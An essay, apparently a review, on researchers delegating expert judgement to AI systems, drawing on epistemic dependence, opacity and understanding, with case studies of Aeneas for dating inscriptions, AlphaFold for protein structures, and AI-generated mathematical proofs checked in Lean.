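# Delegating Expert Judgement to AI Across Academic Disciplines

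## Expert judgement, delegation and understanding

An expert judgement is a conclusion that requires trained discernment because no simple rule settles it. Mathematicians make such judgements when they decide whether a proof holds, as do reviewers when they decide whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Researchers in many disciplines now delegate these judgements to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these systems do a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Others are language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to generate written replies. The practice revives old questions in the philosophy of science, especially what a scholar may accept on another's word and whether a correct answer is enough if nobody can explain it.

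A historian may have to date a damaged Latin inscription that is missing part of its text and may have been moved far from its original location. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a common problem. Historians usually look for parallels, which are inscriptions with similar wording, formulas or provenance, and infer a date from them. Aeneas, a system described in Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), does part of this work. It takes the text and a picture of the stone and returns a ranked list of parallels and a spread of probable dates.

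The historian could use Aeneas as an instrument, running the search and dating the stone from the parallels it finds, without looking at the system's own estimate. Even this use is not quite neutral, because the search shapes what she sees. She could also treat it as an adviser, comparing its estimate with her own reading and sometimes overruling it. Or she could copy the estimate into her catalogue without checking it. Only in that last case has she delegated the judgement, because delegation means letting a system's output stand as the judgement rather than using it as one input to a person's own. Google DeepMind's trial of Aeneas had nearly the same steps. Historians worked alone, then with the parallels, then with both parallels and predictions, and the system also worked by itself.

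In practice, advice can gradually become delegation. A historian who could overrule an AI system's estimates but never does has delegated the judgement, even if her publications describe the system as an aid. Philosophers disagree about how far a person should defer to a more accurate source, where deferring means adopting a judgement because of its source. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a system's output should add to a person's own reasons, not replace them.

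### Taking another's word

Scholars check very little for themselves, so delegating to a machine is less of a break with scholarly habit than it can seem. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief on the word of someone or something whose reasons one cannot check.

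Hardwig described a layman, B, who has no evidence for a claim p but has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thought B's belief in p rational, even if B would not understand A's reasons. B's reasons are odd, though, because they bear on A's competence rather than on p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. A chain of people who each rely on the next must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

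Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig thought that in such a case, either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does.

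A historian who copies a date from Aeneas depends on it much as those physicists depended on each other, but she may be unable to complete Hardwig's chain. A colleague who supplies a date has weighed the evidence. The historian can ask that colleague why she preferred one reign to another, and the colleague's reputation suffers if she was careless. An AI system has no reputation to lose, and although a language model will answer follow-up questions, its answers are output of the same kind and need checking too. Hardwig also allowed a layman to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues, and the company that owns an AI system may well have a stake.

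Scholars disagree about how much this matters. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) starts from the widely held view that collaborative science needs trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who answer for their actions. In a reply, *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann denies that relying on an opaque system requires trust.

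A scholar can use a system's track record in place of an expert's reasons. The track record is how often the system's outputs have matched an answer key, an independent record of the right answers, so its value depends on how accurate the key is. Google DeepMind, for example, scored Aeneas's dating of inscriptions against date ranges that historians had supplied. A good score therefore shows that Aeneas agrees with the historians, and it shows that the dates are correct only to the extent that the historians were right.

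### Complexity and secrecy

A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

The standard account of complexity comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. Almost everything is opaque to somebody by the weaker definition, but Humphreys thought computer simulations met the stronger one, because the machine performs too many intricate steps too quickly for any person or team to retrace or grasp them. In the case of the 99 physicists, by contrast, no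 single author grasped the whole experiment, but each part presumably had someone who could explain what had been done. Boge and Paul Grünke later added a further grade, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one at all can know.

This kind of complexity is not necessarily permanent. Humphreys granted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now handle, that step would no longer be opaque.

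Secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle to understanding. Companies often treat their models as trade secrets, and Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, point out that this makes the models less transparent and less reproducible than those that academics build. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but does little about the complexity. Google DeepMind released the code for Aeneas and its dataset of more than 176,000 inscriptions, so any historian can inspect them. But Aeneas is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical settings adjusted in training. It highlights the parts of an inscription that influenced its estimate of the date, but does not explain why those parts point to one decade rather than another. Commercial language models are usually opaque because of both secrecy and complexity.

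### Correct answers that nobody can explain

Medicine has long used treatments that work for reasons no one fully understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives two examples: doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without one. Anyone who has read the clinical trials knows that lithium works, but understanding it means grasping why it works. People show understanding by explaining something, answering what-if questions about it and extending it to new cases. A psychiatrist who has only the trial results cannot work out from them whether a slightly different compound would work as well.

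The distinction bears on Hardwig's chain. Heidari and Mohseni, drawing on earlier epistemology, hold that knowledge can pass from one person to another by testimony, whereas understanding requires the inquirer's own grasp. On that view, a historian can get a date from Aeneas, but she has to work out for herself why it is right. They therefore separate verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified when researchers have checked it by methods their field accepts, whether or not anyone can explain it. It becomes understood when members of the field can explain, defend and contest it. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment that had passed its trials, provided the scientific record marked it as verified but not yet understood.

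One may object that scientists have always let some of their understanding go. Most physicists take the theory behind their instruments on trust, and most people who run a regression on a computer could not work through the calculation themselves. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, and treat understanding as something that comes in degrees and is distributed across a community. They are concerned about results that *no* member understands.

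*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends this worry with an analogy to chess engines, whose evaluations depend on millions of parameters that do not correspond to the concepts human players use. If AI systems generated scientific theories of that sort, the theories might predict experiments very accurately, but scientists could not argue about them, extend them or tell where they fail. That would be worse than the case of lithium, where people at least understand the chemistry and physiology surrounding the unexplained fact. This is a conjecture about future theories, though, and anaesthesia shows that a field can use an unexplained result for a long time while people look for the explanation.

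### Messeri and Crockett's framework

Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, considered how researchers across a whole discipline might produce more and understand less without noticing. They read recent publications in which scientists proposed uses for AI, and sorted the proposals into four roles.

| Role | Stage of research | Problem it is meant to solve | Typical use |
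|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Too much literature, of uneven quality | Summarising published work, suggesting hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Data collection | Data too slow, costly or difficult to obtain | Simulating the answers of human participants |
| Quant | Data analysis | Data too large or complex for people to handle | Labelling protein functions or the meaning of texts |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Too many submissions, biased reviewers | Screening manuscripts, predicting which findings will replicate |

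Using AI in one role creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce datasets so large that researchers need a Quant to analyse them. This leads to more papers, so researchers then need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to digest them.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI with tasks that seemed objective, required deliberation or came with a heavy workload. Research has all of these features, and they argue that trusting AI exposes scientists to illusions of understanding, in which they believe they understand more than they do. Under the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy believes that she understands the phenomenon, although even a very accurate model may bear little relation to the process that generated the data. Under the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, researchers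 mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all testable hypotheses. Under the *illusion of objectivity*, they believe that an AI system has no standpoint or represents every standpoint, when it reflects the standpoints of its developers and its training data.

The last two illusions arise from what Messeri and Crockett call monoculture. A farmer who plants a single crop gains efficiency but risks losing all of it to one pest. In a scientific monoculture, one kind of method, question or system crowds out the others, so researchers come to share the same errors. Messeri and Crockett cite the spread of online studies in social science as a precedent. Self-report questionnaires are easy to run online, and they became more common than measures of what people do. Messeri and Crockett fear that questions that are hard to quantify could be crowded out in the same way, and that a range of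 standpoints could be lost if a system with only one replaces researchers who differ in background and training. In the Scientific American interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett added that when many fields build on the same underlying model, a single error in it can have widespread effects.

Messeri and Crockett base this argument on published literature and did not measure any harm. Their evidence for the illusions comes largely from other settings. In one study, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, with no basis for doing so. In others, people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge. Those situations differ considerably from a specialist's work in her own field, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether expertise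 protects against such illusions. They also accept that the risk may be low when researchers use AI for routine tasks or for work they could have done themselves.

The argument that AI could lead to a monoculture in research is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone being fooled. If AI-assisted work is faster to produce, it can crowd out other work even when every user is competent. The argument is also easier to test, since anyone with a large enough collection of papers can count their topics and methods.

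### Four possible harms

Delegation could harm a field in four ways, and one could occur without the others. Heidari and Mohseni, for instance, assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science. This removes much of the worry about error but leaves open whether anyone understands the results or could carry on without the system.

An undetected error is a wrong output that enters the scholarly record unnoticed. Human judgement produces errors too, so a system's error rate alone does not reveal this harm. It becomes evident when someone rechecks a sample of accepted outputs against an answer key, or the judgement of experts who have not seen them, and finds mistakes that the original researchers missed.

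A field has lost understanding when it relies on verified findings that none of its members can explain, defend or contest. One can check for this by asking what-if questions, such as how the historian's date would change if the missing line named a different emperor. If neither she nor any colleague can answer without running the system again, the field does not understand the date it relies on.

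Deskilling, or lost skill, is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a system exercises it instead. It becomes visible only when people work without the system and do worse than they did before they began using it, or worse than comparable people who never used it. Deskilling also makes errors more likely to go undetected, because fewer people are able to recognise them.

Research becomes narrower when scholars favour the questions, methods and viewpoints that suit the available AI systems. The sign is that a field's papers become less varied in topic or method while their number holds steady or grows. Historians of the Roman world, for example, might publish many more papers on when and where inscriptions were cut, which the AI model Aeneas can estimate, and fewer on what the inscriptions meant to passers-by.

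## Protein structure prediction with AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which governs what the protein does in a cell and which drugs might bind to it. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is not obvious from the order. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal showed that a protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. Hill and Stein (2026) give his figures in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*: a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so trying ten trillion of them a second would take longer than the age of the universe.

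AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Scientists have spent half a century measuring the shapes of proteins, so there is an unusually good set of measured structures to check its predictions against.

### How experts found the shape

Structural biologists have relied mainly on two experimental methods to determine these shapes. In X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the intensity of the scattered waves. The detector does not record the waves' phase (how their peaks line up), which researchers also need to calculate where the atoms are. They usually solve this problem by molecular replacement, which takes the missing phases from a similar protein whose structure is already known. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30 per cent of their sequence. In cryo-electron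 microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images of them.

Both methods produce a density map, a three-dimensional cloud into which the researcher must fit a chain of atoms. This is fairly routine where the map is sharp. But loops in the chain, or the side chains that stick out from its backbone, may appear only faintly or not at all, and fitting them takes expert judgement. The researcher has to decide whether a faint patch is a side chain, two alternative positions of the same side chain, or noise.

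Determining a single protein structure experimentally takes months to years and costs $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Even the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme to determine structures on an industrial scale, got fewer than 3 per cent of its chosen proteins into the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. The archive holds about 130,000 unique protein structures, covering less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

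Researchers could also model a protein without doing an experiment. If a close relative had a known structure, they used that structure as a template. Otherwise, they could try to simulate the physics. *Starting at Go* recounts that researchers gradually realized physics alone would not give atomic accuracy, and that by about 2010 they were turning to statistical methods.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

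*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that transformed the field. The system first searches databases for related sequences, often from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. This alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may survive only alongside a compensating mutation in the other, so their columns tend to change together even if the two are far apart in the chain. The system can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one.

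A neural network that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer then works on two tables. One contains the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of residues (a residue is one amino acid in the chain) and comes to represent their relative positions. The network passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 successive blocks. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the Evoformer updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both residues to a third.

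The structure module turns these tables into coordinates. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point and facing the same way, and repeatedly shifts and rotates them. It also predicts the angles of the side chains. The whole network then runs several more times on its own output. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects impossible bonds but doesn't make the structure more accurate.

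Jumper and colleagues built some geometry into the network but few chemical rules. For instance, it places hydrogen bonds well without a built-in formula for scoring them. It learned from the experimental structures in the archive up to April 2018, and then also from its own more confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

AlphaFold provides two confidence scores with each structure. The pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test) scores each residue from 0 to 100, estimating how well the distances around it will match those in the true structure. Researchers treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one below 70 as low. For each pair of residues, the predicted aligned error estimates how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. Both scores are necessary because a protein may have two compact parts, or domains,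 that each score above 90 while the predicted error between them is large. A biologist can then rely on the shape of each domain but not on how the two fit together.

### The 2020 blind test and current systems

Every two years since 1994, teams in the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) have predicted structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å), excluding the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. On the organisers' scale of 0 to 100, winning teams had rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, about the level that assessors regarded as equal to experiment.

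Jumper and colleagues reported two main weaknesses in AlphaFold. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it did much worse on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a free website, now offers over 260 million predictions. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes the recent addition of almost two million high-confidence predictions of proteins joined together. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, has released an open rival called ESMFold2, along with a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences.

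Proteins unlike those in the training data remain difficult. Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledged this weakness in February 2026. It claimed, based on its own measurements, that its new drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in one benchmark. Proteins that change shape are also difficult. *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), reports that AlphaFold tends to predict one dominant shape for a protein that has several and does not account for experimental conditions that can alter the shape. ISTA researchers and their collaborators now use experimental data to guide its predictions.

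### Checking predictions against the raw evidence

CASP scores a prediction against a model that experts built, so the score depends partly on the experts' judgement. Some scientists had suggested that where a density map is unclear, AlphaFold might be right and the expert wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, using density maps for 102 crystal structures. They calculated the maps without any information from the experts' models, because including it can bias a map towards the model. When a prediction and an expert's model disagreed, they could use the map to judge which was closer to the truth.

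The experts' models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some predictions were slightly bent or had a domain in the wrong place, but correcting for this raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the expert's model. Proteins flex, so two good measurements of the same protein can differ. To find out by how much, the team compared structures of the same protein from different types of crystal.

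| Comparison | Median difference | Share of residues more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with pLDDT over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction with pLDDT of 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction with pLDDT of 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction with pLDDT under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two types of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, since errors grow as confidence falls. But about one in ten residues that score above 90 is more than 2 Å out, and the score does not identify which ones. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20 per cent of side chains differed from the expert's model, and 7 per cent overall were clearly incompatible with the map. These errors were just as common among the 733 residues that the original publications named, presumably the ones biologists care about most.

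An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it can spoil an attempt to fit a drug into a protein's binding pocket. The sample favoured AlphaFold in one respect, because 86 per cent of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. Many low-scoring regions of human proteins probably have no fixed shape to predict. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that scientists should treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm the details by experiment.

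### What structural biologists did next

The economists Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024. They found no decline after July 2021, when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and the first 365,000 predictions. One would expect a decline if structural biologists had delegated their judgement to AlphaFold. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate. Hill and Stein's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and they warn that scientists may carry on with experiments partly because that is what they trained to do.

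Crystallographers did change their methods. Before AlphaFold's release, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved protein than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points. Of the structures solved by molecular replacement without a similar solved protein, over half of those with a reported starting model had started from an AlphaFold prediction. Researchers use AlphaFold as an adviser here, because they start from its prediction instead of a similar protein's structure and then correct it against the X-ray data.

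AlphaFold may still cause the field to lose a skill. When no structure of a related protein was available, crystallographers used to recover the phases through further experiments. *AlphaFold two years on* suggests that software can now recover them largely automatically for a high percentage of structures. The number of structures deposited cannot show whether fewer people are learning the older techniques.

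Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has narrowed the range of proteins they study. Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins according to how much of each AlphaFold predicts with confidence. They estimate that, for a protein with full coverage, deposits of structures rose by 41 per cent and follow-up work on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel folds became less common. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They found that the share of structural work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend.

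The findings may conflict partly because the two studies make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the field with its own past, so other changes around 2021 could have contributed to their result, although they found no such shift among papers that do not cite AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, which cancels out any effect common to all proteins, including any general push towards novelty that AlphaFold gave the field. I don't expect this to explain the whole conflict, because both teams also tried to count structures from new protein families and got different answers.

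Biologists who use protein structures but do not determine them experimentally are the most likely to delegate. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no earlier structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. For most of the proteins with no earlier structure, AlphaFold's prediction is the only detailed structure available.

### Whether the opacity matters

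AlphaFold's code is public, but its complexity still makes it opaque. Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that such opacity is often harmless. Scientists can use an opaque system's output to decide which hypotheses to pursue without justifying the output itself, because later tests provide the justification. In his view, opacity matters only when scientists treat the output itself as a claim to knowledge.

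Hill and Stein describe work on zebrafish fertilisation that fits this argument well. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that the egg protein Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known protein led the team to propose that three sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and the team then tested this experimentally. Their conclusion rests on those experiments, so it would be just as secure if the prediction had been a lucky guess.

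Duede's argument depends on the test being independent of the prediction, and in crystallography it is only partly independent. A researcher who takes phases from an AlphaFold prediction may get a map that is biased towards that prediction. This does not seem to undermine the argument, at least with good data, because Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold predictions to make their maps, and the maps still showed errors in the predictions.

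A bigger problem is that experimenters will never test most of the 260 million predictions in the database. A biologist who identifies a binding site from one of these predictions and builds on it without further testing is treating the output as knowledge, and by Duede's own standard, AlphaFold's opacity then becomes relevant.

Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main limit on the understanding scientists can get from a model is a lack of evidence linking it to the phenomenon ("link uncertainty"), not the model's complexity or opacity. This defence could also apply to AlphaFold. The blind tests, the comparison with density maps and the confidence scores provide a good deal of such evidence for the folded shape, so a biologist can use a predicted shape to explain, say, why a mutation stops a protein from binding to its partner.

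AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but the evidence does not show how the protein folds into it, so Levinthal's puzzle about how a chain finds its shape remains. Jumper and colleagues extracted the 192 intermediate structures that the network produces for each protein on the way to its answer. The pieces start on top of one another and the network often breaks the chain, which a real protein does not do, so the sequence is not a record of folding, though it may look like one. AlphaFold can also predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule, when its input includes no haem. It must reach the right answer by some route other than the physical cause.

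Sullivan's account sensibly implies that AlphaFold has a strong link to a protein's final shape but lacks one to the folding process. But that link is missing partly because the model is opaque. More blind tests could not show whether the network has learned a principle of folding, since a system could predict every final shape correctly by a process quite unlike nature's. Researchers would have to find out what the network computes. Sullivan could fairly reply that the missing evidence is still what limits understanding, but here the model's opacity makes that evidence hard to get. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without representing the mechanism behind it. That seems a good description of AlphaFold, and psychologists face a similar gap when a system predicts behaviour without explaining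 it.

This objection does not undermine Duede's argument, which concerns justification. An experiment can verify a predicted shape whether or not anyone knows how the protein reached it. Even before AlphaFold, a crystal structure showed only the finished shape, so structural biologists who use a prediction instead of a measurement may take on more error, but they do not lose an explanation of folding.

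## AI-generated proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians want a proof to make them certain that a theorem is true and to explain why it is true. They therefore have more to lose by accepting a proof that nobody can follow than biologists do by accepting a predicted protein structure, because the proof was supposed to provide the explanation.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that for most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so becoming certain of a result also meant learning why it was true. Software can now certify a proof that no one has understood. In November 2026, it certified a proof that resolved the most famous open problem in mathematics, though the proof's own author could not fully explain it.

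### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's essay

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite number of cases, far too many to check by hand, and used a computer to check them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts the long debate that followed over whether an argument that no human can survey is a proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were changing what they meant by proof, because part of their evidence came from something like an experiment. Liu thinks a person with enough time could have done everything the programs of that era did. That is true in principle, but no one has enough time in practice, which is roughly what Humphreys meant by essential opacity.

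In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the result was true. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

He had learned this partly from his own mistake. Early in his career he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. His proofs were correct, but they conveyed little of how he thought, and newcomers saw no reason to join an area whose main problems he seemed to be solving himself. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others the background.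 Many correct theorems arriving quickly can therefore damage a field even when a person proves them.

### Formal proof in Lean

A formal proof spells out every step, including those a written proof leaves to its readers, so a computer can check it. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone relying on a proof still has to make sure that it contains no "sorry", the word Lean uses to mark an unfinished step, and that it depends on no extra axioms. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

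Mathematicians were using Lean before AI systems could write much of it. Peter Scholze, for example, challenged the community to formalise a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, and a team led by Johan Commelin succeeded. That team started from a written proof, but with AI systems the formal proof can come first. A language model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean's kernel will reject them all without anyone reading them, so the first proof a person sees may already be certified.

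Proof assistants such as Lean give mathematics an unusually good way to check whether a proof is valid. However, Lean's kernel does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one that people care about. Suppose someone formalised Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd". Lean would accept a very short proof, but the actual conjecture would remain open. Checking the statement and its definitions still takes expert judgement.

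### The Leiden Declaration, First Proof and Tao's essay

By May 2026, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) followed on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University and was endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. The declaration lists both certainty and understanding as characteristics of proof. It also states that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, however long or difficult it is.

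The declaration's signatories worry about undetected errors, because AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell apart from correct ones. They have the same worry about formal proofs, where the difficulty is translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. They also fear that research will narrow if mathematicians choose questions because AI systems can handle them rather than because experts think they matter. Among other things, the declaration recommends that authors disclose their tools and take sole responsibility for correctness, and that professional bodies consider requiring a human description of the central arguments.

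Most evidence about what AI can do in mathematics comes from announcements of successes that leave out the failures. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, was designed to avoid this. Contributors supply research problems they have solved but not published, and specialists referee the AI systems' answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four systems on ten problems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. That figure pools all four systems, so it overstates what a mathematician using only one of them could expect.

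The third batch of problems came out on 14 October, and five systems attempted it under a 24-hour limit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a harness named ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and the others four, three and none. The scoring ran from −1 to 1, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this design accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. The system that solved three problems declined to answer five others and scored zero on each of those. A mathematician might reasonably prefer such a system to one that answers everything, since a wrong proof can take days to expose.

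Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked readers of *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics. In the essay, which is based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he asked what mathematicians want from solving problems. He argued that solving as many as possible cannot be the whole goal, because many purported solutions are wrong. Verification addresses the errors but still allows proofs that nobody understands. He therefore added that mathematicians must be able to communicate a result clearly, then that the community must digest and accept it, and finally that it should enter the field's standard theory.

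According to Tao, these goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first and the other goals would follow. AI speeds up producing proofs far more than it speeds up understanding them. He expects an age of "proof abundance", in which verified proofs pile up faster than people can write them up readably, referee them or work them into textbooks. He would therefore give less credit for solving a problem first and more for exposition and refereeing.

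Better AI writing would not entirely remove the difficulty. Tao observes that people who write proofs leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain covered in his own frustrated notes, and recalls that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. An AI system may present routine and difficult steps with the same polish, which would make the proof hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

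Results were arriving quickly by the time Tao's essay appeared. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced several of them with its language model Claude. The table lists four results from May to August that Liu describes, and the human work that followed each.

| Month | Result | Evidence that it is correct | Human work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians verified the argument | The same nine explained it |
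| July | Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on when polynomial maps can be undone, in three or more dimensions | A check in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day | Tao explained it |
| August | Hadamard matrices (special grids of +1s and −1s) in twelve sizes where none was known | Anyone can test a matrix by direct calculation | Egan and colleagues analysed their structure |
| August | Alpöge's complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947 | A Lean formalisation; experts find it plausible but are still examining it | Engel wrote a self-contained exposition |

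In each of these cases, mathematicians had something compact enough to study, and they quickly began to explain it. OpenAI also released ten results on 1 August, each with a Lean proof. Researchers in the field complained about credit, raising the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work, which Lean cannot determine.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement and the 722 manuscripts

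The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth force pushes the fluid from outside. A large group of AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks using tools, produced the proof. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), the written version ran to 166 pages and the Lean version to about 230,000 lines.

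Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations break down under a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the dispute over credit that followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Some mathematicians also questioned whether OpenAI's formal statement accurately expressed the informal one. On 11 September, 24 or 25 Fields medallists (reports differ) published a letter about AI and mathematics. On 29 September, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton issued a statement on the responsible release of AI-generated mathematics.

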